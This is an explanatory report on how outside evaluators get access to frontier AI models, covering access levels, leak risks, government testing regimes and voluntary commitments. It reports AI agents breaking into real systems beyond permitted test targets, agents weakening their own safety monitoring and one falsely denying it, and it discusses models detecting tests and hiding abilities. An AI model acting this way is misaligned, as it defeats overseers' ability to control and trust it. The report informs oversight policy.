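
| Access | What the evaluator did | What they could write |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Made 300 attempts with a helpful-only model and the filters off | "We got no usable help in 300 attempts. Other methods might succeed." |
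| Grey-box | Also fine-tuned the model on specialist material and checked the probabilities of correct answers | "Further training did not produce usable help. An attacker with similar skill and resources would probably fail too." |
| White-box | Also suppressed signs of test awareness at several layers, and tried the same methods on 20 copies trained to hide an ability | "We found no sign of a hidden ability. Our methods exposed the one we had planted in 18 of 20 copies." |

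A black-box finding of no usable help in 300 attempts is some evidence. If the model gave usable help in 1% of such attempts, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, but only for similar questions and if the model wasn't holding back.

A grey-box result covers more of what an attacker might try, including stealing the weights and retraining the model. For a claim about dangerous knowledge, a clean result starts to deserve real weight at this level of access, provided the evaluator had time for a serious attempt. The same tests would be much weaker evidence for a claim that the model never deceives its users, because a model that recognised the tests could behave well during them.

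The white-box statement is the most convincing because it includes a measured success rate. If a method that finds 90% of hidden abilities found none, a 20% chance of danger would fall to about 2%. That assumes a model that learned to hide an ability by itself would be as easy to catch as one the evaluator trained to hide one, and nobody can be sure of that.

None of these statements means that the model gives no meaningful help, because whether it helps depends on who is using it. A model that answers hard questions correctly might be useless to a novice who can't carry out the steps, and a model that fails an exam might still save an expert weeks of work. Measuring this takes an uplift study, in which some people attempt a harmless substitute for the task with the model and others attempt it with existing tools such as a search engine. O'Brien notes that these studies are slow and hard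 to fit in before a release. An evaluator could run one with only black-box access to a helpful-only model, and it would test the company's claim more directly than examining the model's activations would.

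## How much does wider access add to the risk of a leak?

Deeper access makes an evaluator's results more useful, but it also lets anyone who breaks into the evaluator's account steal more. The added risk depends mainly on whether the model weights leave the developer's computers, and much less on how many people are allowed to query the model. Companies disclose few security incidents, so nobody can calculate a reliable leak rate for evaluators, and the available evidence is limited to expert ratings and a few known cases.

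### What could leak, and who would gain

| What leaks | Who would gain | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign governments, competitors, criminals | Run the model without filters and retrain it for any purpose |
| Behaviour of an unreleased model | Competitors, investors, attackers | Learn what is coming, or use abilities the public doesn't have yet |
| Test questions | The developer under test, other developers | Train a model to pass |
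| Safeguard designs | People seeking harmful help | Find requests that the filters miss |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Competitors, foreign governments | Build a similar model without paying for the research |

Unlike most of the secrets at risk, test questions belong to the evaluator. If someone at the developer saw them, they could train the model to answer or recognise them, and the next result would mean little. An evaluator who works through the developer's interface reveals every question to the developer, so this kind of access can leak the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's.

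A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's ordinary interface. One evaluator's account adds almost nothing to this risk if the model is already released, because so many customers can already question it. An account adds more if it gives access to an unreleased model or a helpful-only version.

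### Four ways to give access

If a developer sends the evaluator a copy of the weights, the evaluator can run any test, including white-box ones, without showing the developer the questions. But that copy is only as safe as the evaluator's computers. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and weak protections for the leak.

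With a remote interface, the weights stay on the developer's machines. The evaluator can send questions and, if the developer builds the tools, fine-tune the model or examine its activations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls the strongest version "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can indirectly run any process on the model but can't copy its weights. The new routes to theft are a stolen password, an account that stays open after the work ends, and a flaw in the interface.

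A limit on outgoing data can make it very hard to steal weights this way. Suppose a model has a trillion weights that take up one byte each, or a million megabytes in all. An evaluator who receives a million tokens of text a day downloads about 4 megabytes. At that rate, smuggling out the weights would take

1,000,000 / 4 = 250,000 days,

or nearly 700 years. Activations are much bulkier. If the model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the activations for one token fill 2 megabytes, and those for 500,000 tokens take up as much space as the weights. A download allowance that generous could hide a theft. The developer should therefore let the evaluator's analysis run next to the model and send out only the results.

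When evaluators work on the developer's premises, neither weights nor bulk data have to leave the site. Evaluators can inspect records and question staff, as METR and Redwood Research did during their six days at OpenAI. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but thought it was not yet feasible. The main new risk is that a visitor might carry a recorder, photograph a screen or remember a training method. The developer can watch visitors closely, but then it also sees how they test.

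A jointly run secure facility could give evaluators white-box access and more privacy. Staff from both sides would have to approve anything that left the building, so neither side could remove data alone. But the developer would have to copy its weights to the facility, which would create a second place to steal them from. If several developers shared the building, one break-in could expose all their models, much as a break-in at a key escrow agent could expose all its customers' keys. Secure enclaves, which hide data even from a machine's owner, might reduce that danger.

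### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to map these dangers systematically. They consulted 39 people from AI developers, evaluators, security companies, governments and civil society, through individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. The resulting Access–Risk Matrix covers independent evaluators of closed models, not government regulators or police.

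The matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a primary means of attack, and the attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash means there is no rating.

| Type of access | Model theft | Rebuilding its abilities | Altering the model | Bypassing safeguards | Use as a weapon | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
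|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings and standing instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
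| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Access that allows changes to a model's internals has the most "high" risk ratings, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. Its rating for theft is only medium, which makes sense if the evaluator fine-tunes the model through an interface that changes the weights without revealing them.

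Thirteen of the 47 ratings are high. Seven of those concern accidental exposure, stolen credentials or access that should have ended, which are all common computer security problems. A developer can reduce these risks by deleting old accounts and checking its storage settings, without making any test less thorough.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings don't measure how likely a leak is or how much harm it would do. Accidental exposure gets the same high rating for test results and the model's internals, even though an evaluator can replace leaked test questions and nobody can recall leaked weights. Google supported the project, and developers and evaluators took part, so the participants had competing interests in how dangerous access appeared.

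Their proposed mitigations include:

- **Against theft:** secure enclaves, working environments that block exports, logs of each session, and security screening for evaluators' staff.
- **Against rebuilding the model:** access only to what the test requires, reviews of suspicious patterns of questions, and a ban on collecting answers for distillation.
- **Against stolen credentials:** hardware security keys and a check of the evaluator's own security before it gets access.
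- **Against lingering access:** passwords that expire automatically, and searches for dormant accounts.

Developers would run all the technical controls, while both sides would share responsibility for the contracts. This would give a developer considerable power over its own examination. It could use a "need-to-know" rule to protect a trade secret, or to keep an evaluator away from an embarrassing record. The list of mitigations has no separate entry for tampering with a model, although that risk is rated high. But it includes isolated fine-tuning as a defence against safety bypasses, which would also help against tampering, because an evaluator who changed only a disposable copy could not affect the version customers use.

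RUSI's summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* advises against letting security concerns "impede safety-critical evaluation". RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports on a May 2026 meeting where participants said that the shallower access that once seemed sufficient no longer was, partly because models can detect tests. They wanted deeper access, in proportion to the evaluation's purpose and risks.

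### How the risk adds up

Suppose each holder of a model's weights has a 2% chance of a serious compromise each year, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* holders suffers a compromise is

1 − 0.98^n.

One holder gives 2%, five give 9.6% and ten give 18.3%. Over five years, the figure for ten holders rises to about 64%.

The 2% figure is hypothetical, and the risk would differ between real holders. Adding an evaluator with a 0.5% yearly risk to a developer with a 2% risk gives a total of 2.5%. Adding a careless evaluator with a 10% risk instead gives 11.8%. The total risk can therefore depend more on the least careful holder than on the number of holders.

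Leaks at different holders are also unlikely to be independent. Holders may use the same cloud provider or business software, and a foreign intelligence service may attack them all in one campaign. In the extreme case, a single flaw exposes all ten holders or none, so the yearly chance of a leak stays at 2%. But when evaluators work for several developers, a shared flaw can cause more damage at once. In August, OpenAI (2026) described a faulty test environment at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, and said that Irregular had reported related incidents involving other AI companies.

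The calculation assumes that every holder has the weights all year. Suppose instead that the developer keeps them permanently and nine evaluators each hold a copy for four weeks, then delete it. If risk is proportional to time, the total is

1 − 0.98^(1 + 9 × 4/52) ≈ 3.4%,

compared with 18.3% for ten permanent holders. This saving disappears if an evaluator forgets to delete its copy.

Remote access can also reduce the risk because an intruder who breaks into an evaluator may not be able to reach the weights. Suppose one developer holds the weights, four evaluators have year-round accounts, and an intruder who breaks into an evaluator can reach the weights one time in 20. Each evaluator then adds about 0.1% to the risk of a leak, and the total is about 2.4%, a quarter of the 9.6% for five holders with copies. Nobody knows whether one in 20 is right, but a developer could test its own interface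 by hiring people to attack it.

### Are outsiders the weak point?

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, argued that a leak was bound to happen once Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to its unreleased Mythos model. He said that thousands of people probably had access through those companies, and that each additional person made a leak more likely (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

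A leak happened on the day Anthropic announced the plan. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had begun using the model. They guessed its online location from details of Anthropic's naming habits that hackers had obtained from the AI training company Mercor. According to a further passage from Bloomberg's report, quoted in *Tymoteusz's Shortform*, one person also had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for another company.

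The closest recent case to a leak through an evaluator is the one in The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The article doesn't name the company involved, which may have been a commercial contractor and not an independent safety evaluator. The group could use the model, but there was no report that it had taken the weights. According to the article, Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

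LLaMA is the clearest case of weights leaking after a developer shared them with approved outsiders. No independent safety evaluator is publicly known to have leaked the weights of a closed frontier model. But this is weak evidence of good security, because evaluators have rarely had white-box access to such models, let alone a copy of the weights, and a careful thief might leave no trace.

Developers have had serious security failures of their own. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets for stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*).

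In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of secretly recording conversations. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI had found a recorder plugged into the back of a television. The room had no camera, so OpenAI added one, and the FBI says it later filmed the engineer checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, and a hidden microphone would be more useful for learning trade secrets than for stealing model weights.

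Later that month, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they got in through third-party software. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's coverage, adds that the agents reached salary details, meeting notes and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. The agents did not reach model weights, the AI systems' code or customers' conversations with the models.

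The two companies disagree about what the intrusion showed. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, called it a warning to American companies. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post, thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

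The outsiders in that case were suppliers of ordinary office software, not evaluators. An AI company can refuse to let evaluators in and still depend on dozens of outside firms for sales, payroll and messaging. The number of incidents at developers doesn't prove that evaluators are safer, because developers hold far more secrets, all year round, which gives thieves more reason to target them. But the incidents do undermine the assumption that a secret is safe as long as it stays inside the company.

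### What OpenAI changed after tests went wrong

Several outside evaluations in the summer of 2026 failed in another way, when the models reached systems outside the test. OpenAI's statement of August 4 describes two such cases. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test environment. A fictional target happened to share a name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site, where it found and used login details.

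In the other case, the UK AI Security Institute had given models internet access so that they could download hacking tools. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted targets, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model used an access token that another company's AI agent had left in public view. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour.

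Other developers had similar problems. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Meta blamed an independent tester's configuration error after one of its models broke into another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website.

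None of these reports describes a theft of developers' secrets, but they show that evaluators sometimes make the kind of mistake that could leak a secret. Developers make such mistakes too; the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own tests.

In its statement, OpenAI promised to review "in the coming weeks" how it identifies risky tests, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, passwords, monitoring and stopping a test. It also said it would agree on clearer procedures for reporting incidents. The statement contains no new restriction on outside evaluators.

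Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had also begun monitoring its models more closely and isolating its test environments more strongly. Some of its largest planned training runs remained on hold.

If OpenAI's review led it to refuse to weaken safeguards for testing, tests for dangerous abilities would lose much of their value. Restricting internet access would harm most tests less. An evaluator could download the necessary tools in advance and let the model use them offline, although the test would then be less like a real attack.

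## Should developers decide who checks them?

OpenAI could choose its own response to the failed tests because it controls who may use its unreleased models and with which safeguards. Other frontier developers have the same power over theirs. They give outsiders access when they see a reason to, on terms they help write, and the US government has mostly not intervened.

### The developers' case

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, set out the industry's position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It first argues that a developer's own staff know their systems best. To repeat a test, an outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts, scoring rules and settings, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. The forum therefore thinks outside tests can complement internal ones but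 not replace them. It considers outsiders most useful when a model is close to a dangerous threshold, or when a test requires specialist or classified knowledge that the company lacks.

Developers also already guard the weights. The forum wants evaluators to prove they can protect secrets before they receive any, and then to receive only what the test requires. If a model causes harm, the developer is the one likely to face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has a reason to find faults early.

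The last advantage is speed. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI's offices without waiting for a legislature to act.

The White House takes a similar view. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that it wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. "These people are not 12-year-olds," an official told her, adding that worried companies had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". The same official complained that the companies hadn't agreed on anything.

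Expertise and security are good reasons to leave the weights on the developer's computers, but they don't show that the developer should choose the evaluator. A company can keep its weights while someone else decides who tests them. The forum itself acknowledges that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle but important problems that the people who knew the system best had missed. Liability can discourage careful testing as well as encourage it, because a company that expects lawsuits may prefer not to have a damaging finding in writing.

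Speed is the best reason to let developers choose who checks them. Curi found a consensus that Washington was unlikely to act soon, and a test that a company permits this month can catch a problem that tests required by a future law would catch too late.

### The voluntary federal framework

The government's main arrangement for testing new models also depends on the developers' consent. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary scheme for developers. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, notes in *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening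 cybersecurity defenses* that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval.

The agencies met their August 1 deadline. Under the framework, a developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release. The tests and the threshold are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House refused to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

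More than ten companies attended a closed-door meeting about the framework on August 4. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 高 (2026) adds that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the public can't download. Officials would share the details only with companies that attended.

More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy helps the biggest companies because smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left to guess at the rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the text on September 10.

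The secrecy also makes the framework a poor check on developers. If a company releases a model without offering it to the government first, outsiders can't tell whether the company refused or the model fell below the threshold. The threshold concerns hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never reach it.

Participation may be less voluntary than it sounds. 高 cites Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst, who describes the arrangement as a system of "soft compliance" in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House considers its model a national security threat.

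Six companies made broader promises in an agreement with the White House on September 29. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point agreement focused on independent audits and internal controls. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

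The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). That article lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Each company would still hire its own auditor.

### How an evaluator gets in, and on what terms

Outside evaluators can normally test a model only if its developer invites them. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch found that METR seemed to have had no access to new models since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, though many people assumed it had regular access. Google DeepMind had shared two Gemini models with outside groups, but only versions with safety training, and the groups couldn't fine-tune them. Evaluators get access more often now, but companies still decide when to offer it.

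The evaluator then signs a confidentiality agreement. This protects the company's secrets, but it can also prevent evaluators from describing what access they had, which readers need to know to judge a result.

In July 2026, a commenter on Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether METR could complain publicly if a company denied it the access it needed. A METR employee, who didn't remember the exact policy, replied that METR usually does so in its report on the model, but that the answer would depend on its agreement with the company. METR had been able to state publicly that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards.

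Another commenter saw good reasons for an evaluator to keep quiet about having special access. Hackers might target the evaluator, and other groups might pester the company for the same access, making the company less willing to help anyone. Others objected that safety organisations shouldn't make the companies' arguments for them.

The company also sets the time limit, which can be less than a week, and may ask to read a draft of the report before publication. Letting the company remove trade secrets needn't do much harm, but letting it block the report can make the whole check misleading.

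Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and three evaluators each have a 60% chance of finding it, independently of one another. If all three must publish, the chance that the public sees nothing but clean reports is

0.4³ = 6.4%.

If the company can choose which reports to release, the chance that it has at least one clean report to show is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

The evaluators had the same access and did the same work in both cases.

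Finally, the company can end the arrangement or not renew it. Even without a threat, an evaluator that depends on access to new models knows that a hostile report could be its last. The METR employee wrote that METR was "not very adversarial" with the companies from day to day and had powers it didn't use, but considered it important that METR keep editorial control of its reports.

Uninvited researchers have less protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none fully protected outside testing. Company rules prohibited researchers from trying to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to study threats to national security. Companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws.

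Stanford HAI proposed a "safe harbor" that would protect people who test in good faith from such penalties. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for one in March 2024. A safe harbor wouldn't give testers deeper access than ordinary customers have, but it would bar companies from closing their accounts over embarrassing findings.

### The gap between insiders and outsiders

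Even an invited evaluator may have to work with weaker AI than the company's own staff use. Nardo calls this the "model access gap" and gives five possible causes:

- The company never releases its best models.
- It releases them months after its staff start using them.
- Filters block outsiders' work but not employees' work.
- Outsiders can't afford to use the models as heavily.
- Outsiders can't fine-tune the models for their own tasks.

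Nardo guesses that public models will be three to six months behind the best internal ones. A delay of the same length matters more as progress speeds up. In a forecast Nardo cites, AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while models three months older make it about twice as fast, so insiders work about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders. By February 2029, the two speed-ups are 84 times and 9 times, so insiders work about nine times as fast as outsiders.

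These figures are speculative, and Nardo expects them to exaggerate the gap because outsiders mostly do other kinds of work. But evaluators already rely on AI to read more material than people can, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. A team with older agents would probably miss more.

Nardo is mainly concerned with outsiders who want to use the best models for their own research. A commenter pointed out that people who study the models need other things, such as fine-tuning and access to the model's internals. A company could therefore give an evaluator its newest model as a research assistant without letting anyone examine how it works. Filters can interfere with both kinds of work. Commenters reported that safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model were blocking safety research, and that Apollo had no version without the strict filters on AI research.

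### What companies disclosed about their promises

The companies' record on earlier promises gives some idea of how well voluntary commitments work. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments to the White House, including ones on outside testing, watermarking and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what each company had done to meet them.

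They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored at least 60%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

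Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. With three indicators and 16 companies, that is 8 points out of a possible 48. Eleven companies scored zero.

The study measured how much of the companies' conduct outsiders could confirm, and they could confirm almost nothing about weight security. A score of zero doesn't prove that a company guards its weights badly. Publishing details of its defences could help thieves, some of the companies hardly develop models, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

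Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and came with no way to monitor them. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success, and suggest that companies publish a progress report after six months, for example.

### When companies report their own failures

Developers have sometimes disclosed much more than the law required. In September 2026, after identifying six new incidents, OpenAI proposed a voluntary procedure for publicly reporting its models' misbehaviour. Curi reports that outside auditors would help with the more complex cases. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

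Four days later OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this themselves.

These disclosures are the best evidence that developers can be trusted to report on themselves. A company that expected a fine for every incident might search for them less thoroughly or describe them less frankly.

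But the company also chooses what to disclose and when. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the government could not check for itself what the agent had done or whether other systems had the same weakness.

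Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but was "only based on their goodwill". Voluntary disclosures are also hard to compare. A company that publishes 19 incidents may look more dangerous than a rival that publishes none, even if the rival's agents behave worse or nobody there is watching them. Common rules on which incidents to report, and how soon, would make comparisons fairer to companies that are open about their failures.

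### What California's law requires

California has turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. As passed, it required large frontier developers to:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators;
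- report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the expertise. Government bodies can then verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

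California's SB 53 does much more to secure disclosure than verification. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI was arguing against a national version of the law, so it had reason to stress the weaknesses. But Singer and colleagues, who consider SB 53 a critical first step, also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government is told enough about serious incidents. One co-author of theirs has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

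Whistleblowers may help less than supporters of California's AI law hoped. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law's main protections, as passed, covered employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who noticed a falsified test result might not qualify.

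The definition of an incident is narrow too. Under the original text, a model that escapes its developer's control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because its effects were minor. The agent that lied about weakening OpenAI's monitoring might have, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did. Any report would have gone to the state, not directly to the public.

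The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, because it is much harder to catch a company breaking a promise of "appropriate" measures than breaking a precise safety rule it has published. In August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself had called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards".

Companies could remove some of these weaknesses without a new law. They have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, and the contracts could let each auditor publish its findings after a fixed period, with only trade secrets and security details removed. The contracts could also let the auditor announce that a company had restricted its access or ended the work early. The company would keep its weights but could no longer release only the favorable reports.

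## Should governments hold the access?

An auditor hired by an AI company can see only what the contract allows. A government can require access by law, with fines for companies that refuse. The EU has such a law. The United States and Britain still test models mainly by agreement, so their officials need the company's consent, as private evaluators do.

### The case for governments

Legal power matters most if the developer with the most dangerous model is also the least willing to show it to anyone. Suppose a test finds a dangerous ability 90% of the time, but a developer that suspects a problem accepts the test only half the time. The chance of finding the ability is

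0.5 × 0.9 = 45%.

A test with a 99% success rate would raise the chance to only 49.5%, while making the original test compulsory would raise it to 90%.

Governments also know things that private evaluators don't. An official who can read classified research on chemical weapons can tell whether a model's answer solves a problem that has defeated real weapons makers or just repeats a textbook. Intelligence reports may show which groups want such help and how skilled they are. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, accepts that outsiders are useful when a test requires classified knowledge. Staff with security clearances have also passed background checks, and they can go to prison for leaking, which should deter them more than a confidentiality agreement would.

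A public agency doesn't need fees from the companies it tests, so it won't lose a customer by writing an unfavorable report. Legislators can question its director, courts can overrule its decisions, and voters can remove the politicians responsible for it. But these checks work only if people can find out what the agency did.

### What governments hold now

The main American testing body is part of NIST, the standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use.

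CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers. It signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The new agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). By May 2026, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*).

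President Trump's June executive order created a second voluntary route, through the security agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered". The review lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer shares the model even with other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Thirty days is about 21 working days, so the longest review under the order is about as long as the shortest that Charnock and colleagues would accept for a minor update.

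The UK AI Security Institute also depends on companies' consent. Companies have given it details of their safeguards, but sometimes less than a week of access to a model. The institute publishes some of its findings, including joint reports with its American counterpart in 2024, and gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that others can run similar tests.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compel access under two articles of the AI Act cited in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if the documents don't settle whether the company is obeying the law, or if it needs to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and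 can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

Companies' duties under these rules began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. It can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

| Arrangement | Compelled or voluntary | Depth of access | What the public can read |
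|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | Unreleased models, some with reduced safeguards | Some past evaluations, but no recent research |
| US executive order | Voluntary | Up to 30 days with a covered model | The order, but not the framework, tests or threshold |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Varies by company; has included details of safeguards | Selected findings and testing software |
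| EU AI Office | Compelled | Documents, the model and source code | The legal powers and grounds for using them; no general duty to publish evaluations |

RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. They may speak more freely to testers who can't fine them. A legal order can force a company to hand over a document or a login, but evaluators also need engineers who will explain a strange result. The British institute may therefore learn more from a willing company than the AI Office could from an unwilling one, though it would learn nothing from a company that declined to cooperate.

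### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

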